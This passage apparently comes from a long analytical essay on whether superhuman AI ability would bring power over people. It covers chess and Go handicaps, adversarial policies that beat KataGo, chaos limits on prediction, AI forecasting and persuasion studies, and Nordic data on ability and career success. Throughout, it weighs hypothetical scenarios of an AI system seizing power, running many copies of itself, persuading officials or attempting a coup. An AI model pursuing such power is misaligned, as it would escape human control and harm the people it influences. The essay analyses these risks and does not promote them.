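Leela's results depended on specialized training as well as general strength. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, yet Navara won easily and Liang lost heavily nine months later. The main change between the two matches was that Leela's developers had replaced its ordinary network with one trained to play a piece down. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in such games the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension. The program avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated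 until its opponent makes a mistake. Kaufman argues that avoiding exchanges makes sense against any opponent, not just people, because being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than being behind by five to four.

More time to think helped human players as much as a lot of extra material. Kaufman compared Leela's results without a rook in long games and in blitz games against members of the world's top 50. He estimated that Leela with this handicap was evenly matched with a player rated 2,321 in long games and one rated 2,909 in blitz, a difference of about 600 points. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473, far below Caruana, won his match with an hour on the clock. But people still had to play almost perfectly to win. In the long games at rook odds in Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 92%.

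Leela's skill therefore made up for a missing knight against most grandmasters in fast games, and for a missing queen when they had one minute. Material still mattered, as even a perfect player cannot win with only a king. Kaufman estimates that in long games a strong grandmaster is an even match for Leela without a knight, and a player one rank lower is an even match for it without a rook. The best players could beat Leela without its queen if they had a little more than a minute.

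Human players could also aim for a draw, which was easier than winning because Leela often let an opponent with a large advantage repeat moves. Below Kaufman's post about Nakamura's defeat, Pablo Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2,082, posted three draws against the version without a rook. He built a wall of pawns and moved his king back and forth behind it, once for most of a 125-move game. He may have played other games that he did not post, but in these three an amateur who only wanted to avoid defeat managed it at the same speed at which Nakamura lost his match. Benjamin used a related approach to win. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, both of his wins came from blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been a weakness of chess programs.

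### Two stones in Go

In Go's centuries-old handicap system, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one grade. The amateur grades run from 30 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, a span of 36 steps, and professionals rank above them.

Machines' lead over the best professionals looks small on this scale. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played his farewell match against HanDol, a Korean program. He won one of the two games in which he received two stones, and lost the game without a handicap. Programs have improved since then, but professionals have traditionally guessed that three or four stones would be enough against a perfect player.

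A handicap stone in Go is worth more between experts than between beginners, because experts waste less of the advantage, so the top of the handicap scale is more compressed than the bottom. Even with some allowance for that, win rates can make a superhuman program's lead look larger than handicaps do. A program that wins nearly every even game may lose half its games after giving its opponent two stones. Handicaps are a better guide to how large a head start the weaker side needs, which is closer to what people would want to know about a more capable AI system than how often it wins on equal terms.

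### A blind spot

A superhuman player can also have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The new program usually lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring.

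People could learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The program that discovered the method was otherwise so bad at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat it.

A weak amateur could thus beat the attacking program, which could beat KataGo, which could beat every professional who played it in the normal way. No set of ratings can describe these results, because ratings rank players in a single order. Grace relied on the same assumption when inferring, from a newer AlphaGo beating an older one, that the newer one could beat Ke Jie. That inference was probably correct, but beating one opponent is not always evidence of being able to beat another.

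The weakness was hard to remove. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added examples of the trap to its training, but a new attacker still beat the retrained program in 91% of games. Tseng's team then trained an attacker and a defender against each other in repeated rounds, and a fresh attacker beat the defender in 81% of games. They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games against an attacker. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

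This supports Hobbes's view that a weaker party can find a way to hurt a stronger one. But the researchers had a copy of KataGo to experiment on, they could lose as often as they liked, and KataGo did not learn between games. People would have similar advantages over an AI system they could test in private before releasing it. They would have much less chance of finding a blind spot in a system that was already working against them and could correct its own mistakes.

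### What a board leaves out

Some features of games make machines look more capable than they would elsewhere. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a program can simulate the game exactly and practise without limit. By June 2024 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself. No system can run an election or a war billions of times to learn what works, and a simulation of either would contain errors that the system might exploit without learning anything useful. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own puzzles, which are closed worlds where the same action always has the same result.

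Games also prevent people from using some of their best defences. Nakamura could not recruit ten more players, change the rules halfway through or switch off Kaufman's computer. Nor could he offer Leela a bargain that benefited both sides, because one player's win is the other's loss. A machine also has full control of its pieces in a game, whereas an AI system that relied on human helpers would have to keep persuading them.

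Other features of chess make machines look weaker than they might be elsewhere. Restrepo's wall held because a chess game ends in a draw when the same position keeps recurring. Politics and business have no such rule, so an opponent who cannot get through today can return with better tools. A chess player who starts without a rook can also replace it only by getting a pawn to the far side of the board. An AI system that began with few resources could earn money, win allies or run more copies of itself, so its handicap might shrink long before the contest was over.

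## Tests of how far machines can exceed human experts

Machines play chess far better than the best humans, but playing chess is not a way to seize power. The narrow-range argument depends on machines surpassing people by a wide margin at tasks such as predicting what rivals will do and persuading others to help. A task's headroom is how far performance can rise above the best humans before it reaches a limit.

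AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to show how the room to outperform human experts varies. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because nearly every child learns to force a draw, while chess has plenty. Planning ahead in pinball has little, because nobody, however clever, can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces. Several writers think the tasks that matter for power are more like pinball than chess.

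### Tools and irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people owe their abilities more to tools and training than to biology. Someone brought to the present from the prehistoric savanna could not predict an election, although her brain would be much like a modern pollster's, because she would lack the pollster's surveys and statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that people can learn to use.

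Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think that in many others, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. Irreducible error is the error that remains in even the best possible prediction, because the outcome is partly random or data are missing. Suppose trained forecasters get 22 of every 100 elections wrong, and a perfect forecaster with the same data would get 20 wrong. AI could then avoid at most two of the forecasters' 22 errors.

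In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so it would be surprising if they had reached the maximum possible. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he was treating human ability as fixed by biology, an assumption they rejected. They added that irreducible error can change, since better polling reduces it and research done with AI might too. They claimed that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, so a well-trained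 team with modest software can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

The forecasting prediction is informative about human ability only if the human team's tools are "simple", meaning much weaker than the machine it is competing against. A team that could use the best AI forecaster could copy its answers, so the machine could never beat it by much. People in that position would keep up with AI only as long as they had an AI system they could trust.

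### A rounder ball

In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, wrote that improving intelligence is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder". Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing changes little. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently an agent turns information into skill, and such a ratio has an upper bound.

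He granted that clever individuals have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have greater speed and perfect memory. But he thought people could get most of those advantages from notebooks, computers and other external aids.

Knowing that a bound exists does not tell us how close people are to it. If people extract 80% of the useful information in their experience, a perfect learner could extract only a quarter more, but if they extract 1%, it could extract a hundred times as much. The saturating curves for power have the same problem. Chollet's comparison of increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder assumes that people are already fairly close to the bound.

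The economist Noah Smith discussed Chollet's posts in his newsletter Noahpinion, where he had suggested something similar a year earlier. In Smith's view, people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in scarce data and forming good judgements from them. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but Smith supposes he would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, a choice that may leave no room for vastly superhuman ability.

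Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks reasoning fills the spaces between known facts. In mathematics and programming, those spaces are well behaved and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner gains a great deal. But most of the world consists of complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to collect new facts.

Smith still thinks machines could make a significant difference, partly because factories can produce more chips whenever someone pays for them, while nobody knows how to raise the human birth rate by much. He also proposes that some parts of the world may follow what he calls cloud laws, regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. For example, linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress, but language models learned to converse without anyone finding the rules.

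If economics or politics follows cloud laws, some of the error that now seems irreducible is irreducible only for people. A coin toss looks random to a person watching it, but a robot with a fast enough camera might predict how the coin will land. So even if every human expert fails at a task, a machine might still do better. Ruling that out requires a reason that applies to any predictor.

### What chaos rules out

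Chaos theory limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict some systems. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the state of everything in nature at one instant and could calculate the whole future from it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that real measurements always contain some error. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a tiny one eventually ruins the forecast.

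Let δ be the error in the first measurement and Δ the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. If λ is the rate at which errors grow, the error after time t is δe^(λt). It reaches Δ at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten days.

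According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. Someone who knew the position to within the width of an atom would be wrong by more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, after 12 bounces. Knowing the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

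Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes a proposal by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that forecasts of certain fluids with motion on many scales have a time limit that reducing the initial error cannot extend. This can happen if small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose that measuring eddies half as wide adds four days to a forecast, halving the width again adds two days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. Finer measurements could then never add more than eight days in total.

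Human brains are partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that errors in predicting chaotic activity among neurons typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. By the formula above, measuring that activity a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than seven seconds. AI Impacts therefore dismisses stories in which an AI system wins by making one remark that changes someone's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events, because no intelligence could foresee the whole chain.

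However, people are still predictable in some ways. A commuter will probably catch the same train tomorrow even if her neurons are chaotic. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. An agent seeking power would mostly want to predict things like whether a bank will lend to it or a general will obey an order, and these may not depend on the details of anyone's neurons.

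### Steering without foresight

An agent that can intervene often needs much less foresight than one that can only watch. Someone balancing a broom on her palm doesn't know which way it will lean in ten seconds, but she can keep it upright by moving her hand whenever it starts to tip.

The essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* uses the game to argue for limits on intelligence. Readers objected that professional players avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. One commenter quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until exhaustion stops them. If a player could correct the error in the ball's path after every bounce, the error would never grow beyond five times its starting size, even after ten thousand bounces.

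Another commenter gave the example of the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems hold it because they react very quickly, so they do not need to be very clever. Fast reactions or powerful interventions can make up for poor predictions.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that to control a chaotic system, a controller must act on the same sort of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, before the error grows too large. To control a brain completely, a controller would need to make precise microscopic changes inside the skull more than once a second, which AI Impacts concludes nobody could do.

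Ordinary influence over people requires far less prediction. A salesman watches a customer's face and changes his approach when she hesitates, without predicting what her brain will do. An AI system that talks to an official every day could correct its mistakes in the same way, whereas a system that could send the official only one letter would have to get everything right in advance. The limits from chaos therefore depend heavily on how much contact the system has with the people it is trying to influence.

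Chaos limits how far ahead both machines and their human opponents can predict, so it can narrow a capability gap without making it harmless. If neither side in a war can predict more than a week ahead, a general who can predict six days ahead is at a disadvantage to one who can predict seven, but the gap between them is much smaller than it would be if there were no limit on prediction.

### Parity with the best forecasters

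Tests that compare machines with human experts are the most direct evidence of how far machines can exceed them. The result can be parity, meaning the data show no clear difference between them, or a lead for one side. A lead is small if better preparation or a larger team could cancel it, and large if it would survive any realistic effort to close it, as machines' lead in ordinary games of chess does.

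Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at assigning probabilities to future events. Gardner writes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that by the end of 2024, no AI system had placed even 100th in one of the major forecasting competitions. AI systems have since risen quickly in the rankings.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, generates dataset questions automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It also takes market questions from forecasting platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

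The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. All of these are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but that doesn't show that the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters.

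On market questions, Cassi AI's system became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched superforecasters in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the results were more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

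### Good Judgment's reply

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, criticizes the human baseline, which comes from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment Project research found that teams consistently outperform individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which emphasized teams.

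Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy. Market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can base much of an answer to either on sports or climate records, but decision-makers usually want to know about new situations with little data.

The company also objects that models may copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A system that repeats the market's price can do as well as the market without any judgement of its own. Copying could therefore explain parity on market questions, but not a lead over the market. It also explains less about results on dataset questions, which do not come from prediction markets.

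Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave it a probability of 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s.

One correct forecast made with 100% confidence is weak evidence of skill. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 92% scores 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% scores 0. If it doesn't, they score 0.85 and 1. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% therefore improves the average score only if the true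 probability is above 96%, and it takes many such events to show that it is.

Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasters being worth paying for, while the companies on the leaderboard would benefit if people believed the opposite. Good Judgment admits that the comparisons from its client work rest on a small sample. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting someone who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with the help of AI forecasts. Trading profits would answer the copying objection, because nobody can beat a market by repeating its prices. But Alexander allows that the result could be luck, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

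Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares machines with its professional forecasters on fresh questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline. Good Judgment quotes Metaculus's report that the professionals have led the language models "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. This contradicts the claim that machines generally forecast as well as professionals, though the competitions use only short-term questions.

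### How much room is left above forecasters

Parity shows where machines are now, but not where they will stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander tries to estimate the limit. He uses a scale loosely based on Metaculus results and gives these approximate positions, some of which he guessed:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who answers 50% to everything | −20 |
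| Average person | 0 |
| Best ordinary AI model | 20 |
| Average of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The best AI forecaster is a little below the professionals on this scale and further below the best team. No one could reach 100, because some events are unpredictable in principle. The highest achievable score is somewhere between 50 and 100, but it is not known where.

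Daniel Reeves argues that machines have little room to outdo human experts at prediction. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that the typical error of prediction markets was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for box-office takings. If the combined judgement of many bettors adds so little, most of the remaining uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

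Alexander answers that sport is a misleading example because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain so that people will watch. Salary caps and player drafts make teams more equal. In sport, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than that of someone who always said 50%. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, the professionals' advantage over such guessing is about 0.13, so forecasters can evidently learn more about world events than about sports results.

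Alexander roughly estimates the ceiling by assuming that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. If the gain matches the step from simple models to prediction markets, AI forecasters reach 56. If it matches the lead of the forecasting team Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters, they reach 65. A comparison with chess handicaps gives 85. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, AI forecasters at these three levels would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%, respectively.

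These are guesses built on other guesses, as Alexander more or less admits, and there is no strong reason to expect AI's advance to match the size of any earlier one. But they show how a forecaster could be clearly superhuman and still often be wrong. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that machines will go far beyond top humans rather than stop near their level.

The value of such a lead depends on how often the forecaster can use it. Suppose a system could find bets priced at 50% that it would win 54% of the time, and staked 8% of its current money on each. After 1,000 independent bets, it would typically have about 25 times the money it started with. In practice, its large bets would move the prices and shrink the profit. An agent deciding whether to attempt a coup can use its lead only once, and a 54% chance of success is hardly better than a coin toss.

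### Persuasion by text

Machines have a clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

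The human side had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the table, shifts in opinion and AI's leads are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
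|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved, but by so little that it could be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no person's estimated effect on opinion was above 9.9 points, while AI's average was 13.9.

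AI's lead over the coached debaters was almost as large as the five-point gap between those debaters and random members of the public, so it was substantial relative to the spread of human ability on this task. But AI moved opinion only about 1.4 times as far as the best human group did.

### An advantage in speed

Before coaching, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

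The likely explanation is that AI made more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well, and participants could rarely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

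This fits part of Chollet's view. Per word, the machine argued no better than a well-prepared debater, so its advantage came from speed, which he had listed among machines' advantages other than intelligence. But a machine arguing with people in real life would have no reason to type slowly. Chollet expects people to make up the difference with tools, which the experiment did not allow. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done much better.

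A team might also help, since six debaters could together write about as many words in 95 seconds as the machine wrote in one reply, if they could divide the work without contradicting each other. The study paid each debater £30 an hour, so a team of six would cost £180 an hour to talk to one person. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so its advantage would be far greater in a mass campaign than in a single chat.

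The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI ahead by 1.5 points. One conversation with a stranger had a lasting effect, but it was too small to give anyone control over what other people believe.

The study did not test speech or face-to-face meetings, and it did not include politicians, experienced negotiators or friends the participants already trusted. Someone trying to win over a general or a minister would usually be competing with such people.

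### What has become of the two predictions

*AI is not normal technology* claims that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The forecasting prediction has held so far. On ForecastBench, machines have at most matched individual superforecasters rather than teams, and professional forecasters are still ahead on Metaculus. But a modest further improvement would put machines ahead of superforecasters working alone. A new contest against well-organised teams would show whether people can stay ahead by cooperating.

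The persuasion prediction is harder to judge because it was about getting people to act against their own self-interest, and people can change their minds about a policy without doing so. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

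Donating to a children's charity goes against a person's narrow financial interest, but many donors are doing something they value. Handing one's savings to a fraudster would be a better test of the prediction, but no ethical experiment could include it. The stakes were also tiny. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either kind of conversation on a new decision to donate.

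The prediction about self-interest has therefore not clearly failed. The evidence against the reasoning behind it is stronger, at least for persuasion by text. If trained people had been close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have raised three times as much as professional canvassers or moved opinions further than every group of experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended both predictions in September 2025, before these results. In the same reply, they said that AI as Normal Technology does not depend on AI capabilities ceasing to improve. They expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, and wrote that a new breakthrough should not make readers more doubtful of their view. If both predictions proved wrong, that would undermine their claim that important tasks have little headroom, but not their separate claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside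 the systems, where better design cannot remove them.

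## Whether greater ability brings greater power

For decades, the armed forces of Sweden, Finland and Norway tested the reasoning of nearly every young man they called up. Tax and employment records show those men's later earnings and jobs. Together, these records give some of the best evidence on how much ability helps people succeed.

### Top earners in three countries

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their wages around the age of 40. Better-paid men had higher scores across most of the wage range, but above about €60,000 a year the average levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score higher than that of about 84% of men. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

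The Swedish test sorts men into nine bands. The top 1% of earners averaged below the eighth band, whereas all of them would have come from the highest band if pay had followed ability exactly.

Keuschnigg and his co-authors attribute the pattern to family advantages and luck. They draw on a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which is explained in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In the model, each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled agents gain little from this because they already succeed most of the time. Moderately skilled agents gain more, and there are far more of them, so the few who start with a lucky streak come to outnumber the most skilled among the top performers.

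Finnish records show no such plateau. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) compares the earnings of 336,000 men at the same ages. His curve looks much like the Swedish one for the lower nine-tenths of earners, then steepens. In the top 1% of earners, 29% had scored in the highest band. He and two colleagues later compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply among the highest earners in both countries.

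Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. One of his suggestions is that some of the best-paid Swedes take their income as capital gains, which wage records miss. Another is that Swedes who later became rich had tried less hard on the test. The top 1% of the Swedish sample was also only about 600 men, compared with more than 3,000 in Finland. The plateau is weak evidence about how ability and success are related in general until somebody finds it in another country.

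The top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway scored on average one standard deviation above men with median earnings, so many of them were only moderately clever. Marginal Revolution cites this result to support the claim that top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong. The studies differ on the shape of the curve relating scores to earnings near the top, but they find about the same scores for top earners.

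### Reading the curve the other way

All these curves show how able successful men are. For the question of power, it matters more how successful able men are, and the answers can be very different. Suppose 100 men in a town of 10,000 are brilliant, and brilliance makes a man ten times as likely to reach the top:

| | Men | Chance of reaching the top | Men at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 100 | 10% | 10 |
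| Everyone else | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |

Brilliance is an enormous advantage, but more than 90% of the men at the top are not brilliant. Someone who met only the successful men would conclude that ability hardly matters.

Saturation would require success to stop rising with ability. The Swedish plateau does not show this, even if it is real. In Terviö's own data, average earnings rose with test scores at every level, and slightly faster near the top. He also cites a Finnish study of patents, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

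Earnings are a poor measure of power, though. A surgeon may earn several times as much as a colonel but have no authority to give orders outside the operating theatre. The extra income associated with a higher IQ is also too small to help anyone overcome much resistance. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) cites a very rough estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

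### Executives and politicians

People who run companies and governments have power over others. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* examined 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had been chief executives. It used three traits the army had recorded when the men were about 18: the test score, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability.

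The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for all three traits combined. The psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the test score did. The three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

About 17% of these chief executives came from the 4% of men with the highest test scores, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. But nearly all of the men in the group never did. For every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred managers had a better combination of traits than the median such executive but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. Adams and colleagues conclude that a good combination of traits may be necessary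 for getting the job but is not sufficient.

They also found that chief executives' pay rose with the three traits in nearly a straight line. This fits poorly with a plateau among the best-paid men in the same country, though chief executives are only a small part of that group.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 200,000 Swedes who ran for local or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. Test scores were available for men born between 1951 and 1980. Average ability rose at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in other elite occupations.

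Family background does not explain the politicians' greater ability, because they were also more able than their siblings. Their parents had almost the same spread of incomes and social classes as the whole population. Grace describes the difference between elected representatives and other people as a slightly shifted curve rather than a radically different one.

At the top of the ranking, Swedish members of parliament were abler as a group than mayors, but not clearly more powerful. Dal Bó and colleagues say that many Swedes consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

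Ability helped these men mainly because other people valued it. Swedish parties decide the order of names on the ballot, and they promoted abler candidates. Company boards do something similar when they choose a chief executive. A party or board could refuse to promote an AI system however capable it was, so ability might not give AI the same advantage. But if firms and voters found that machines made better decisions, they could promote them in the same way, and machines could gain power without any struggle.

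### One child in ten thousand

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, provides more evidence about people of very rare ability than an army test with nine bands can. Its researchers gave children of about 12 the SAT, an American university entrance test intended for 17-year-olds. Few 12-year-olds get close to full marks, so the test can separate the very able from the extraordinarily able.

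Camilla Benbow, David Lubinski and their colleagues spent decades following children who were in the top 1% of ability for their age. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned doctorates, published research, obtained patents and reached high incomes at clearly higher rates than those in the bottom quarter. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold, the two groups should have done about equally well.

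Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, studied 259 people whom a similar programme at Duke University had identified as being in the top one in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates (compared with one or two per cent of American adults), 9% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at a university.

These results are good evidence that achievement in science and scholarship keeps rising with ability, at least within the human range, but they are weaker evidence about power. Universities and patent offices reward the kind of reasoning that the SAT measures, and writing a thesis doesn't require defeating an opponent. Many of Makel's subjects did hold senior posts in major organisations, but they got there through the same boards and committees as everyone else, and nothing in their careers resembles one person subduing the rest.

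### Limits of the evidence from careers

The highest band on the Swedish test starts 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so it groups a man who ranks first among 25 with one who ranks first among a million. If the second man were ten times as likely as the first to become prime minister, no one could tell from the records.

Luck also hides the effect of ability. A person has only one career, and a recession or a bad boss at 25 can spoil it. Like irreducible error in forecasting, luck limits how closely results can follow skill. But luck averages out over many attempts. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself, each trying a different scheme, would depend much less on luck than a young lawyer who wants to become a judge, unless the first failure alerted everyone to the other schemes.

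Many able people also have no interest in power. Most Swedish councillors receive only small fees for attending meetings, so a gifted engineer who becomes one gives up evenings and sometimes income. Suppose only one in 20 very able people tries for high office, and a quarter of those succeed. Then about 1% of very able people hold high office, and ability appears to bring little power, even though it brings a great deal to those who use it to seek power. An AI system that consistently sought power would be more like the people who try for office than like very able people in general.

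Grace counters that novelists, actors and comedians, who use their minds to impress an audience, seem to become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world. She would expect the opposite if intelligence were so useful for strategy. She allows that the pattern may just reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

Studies of people also do not show what would happen far outside the human range. An ability that has little effect on power among people could have a large effect at much higher levels. Fast runners do not travel much further in a year than slow ones, because people make few of their journeys by running, but cars and aeroplanes have greatly increased how far people travel. Alternatively, power might rise steadily with ability among people but level off just above the best of them.

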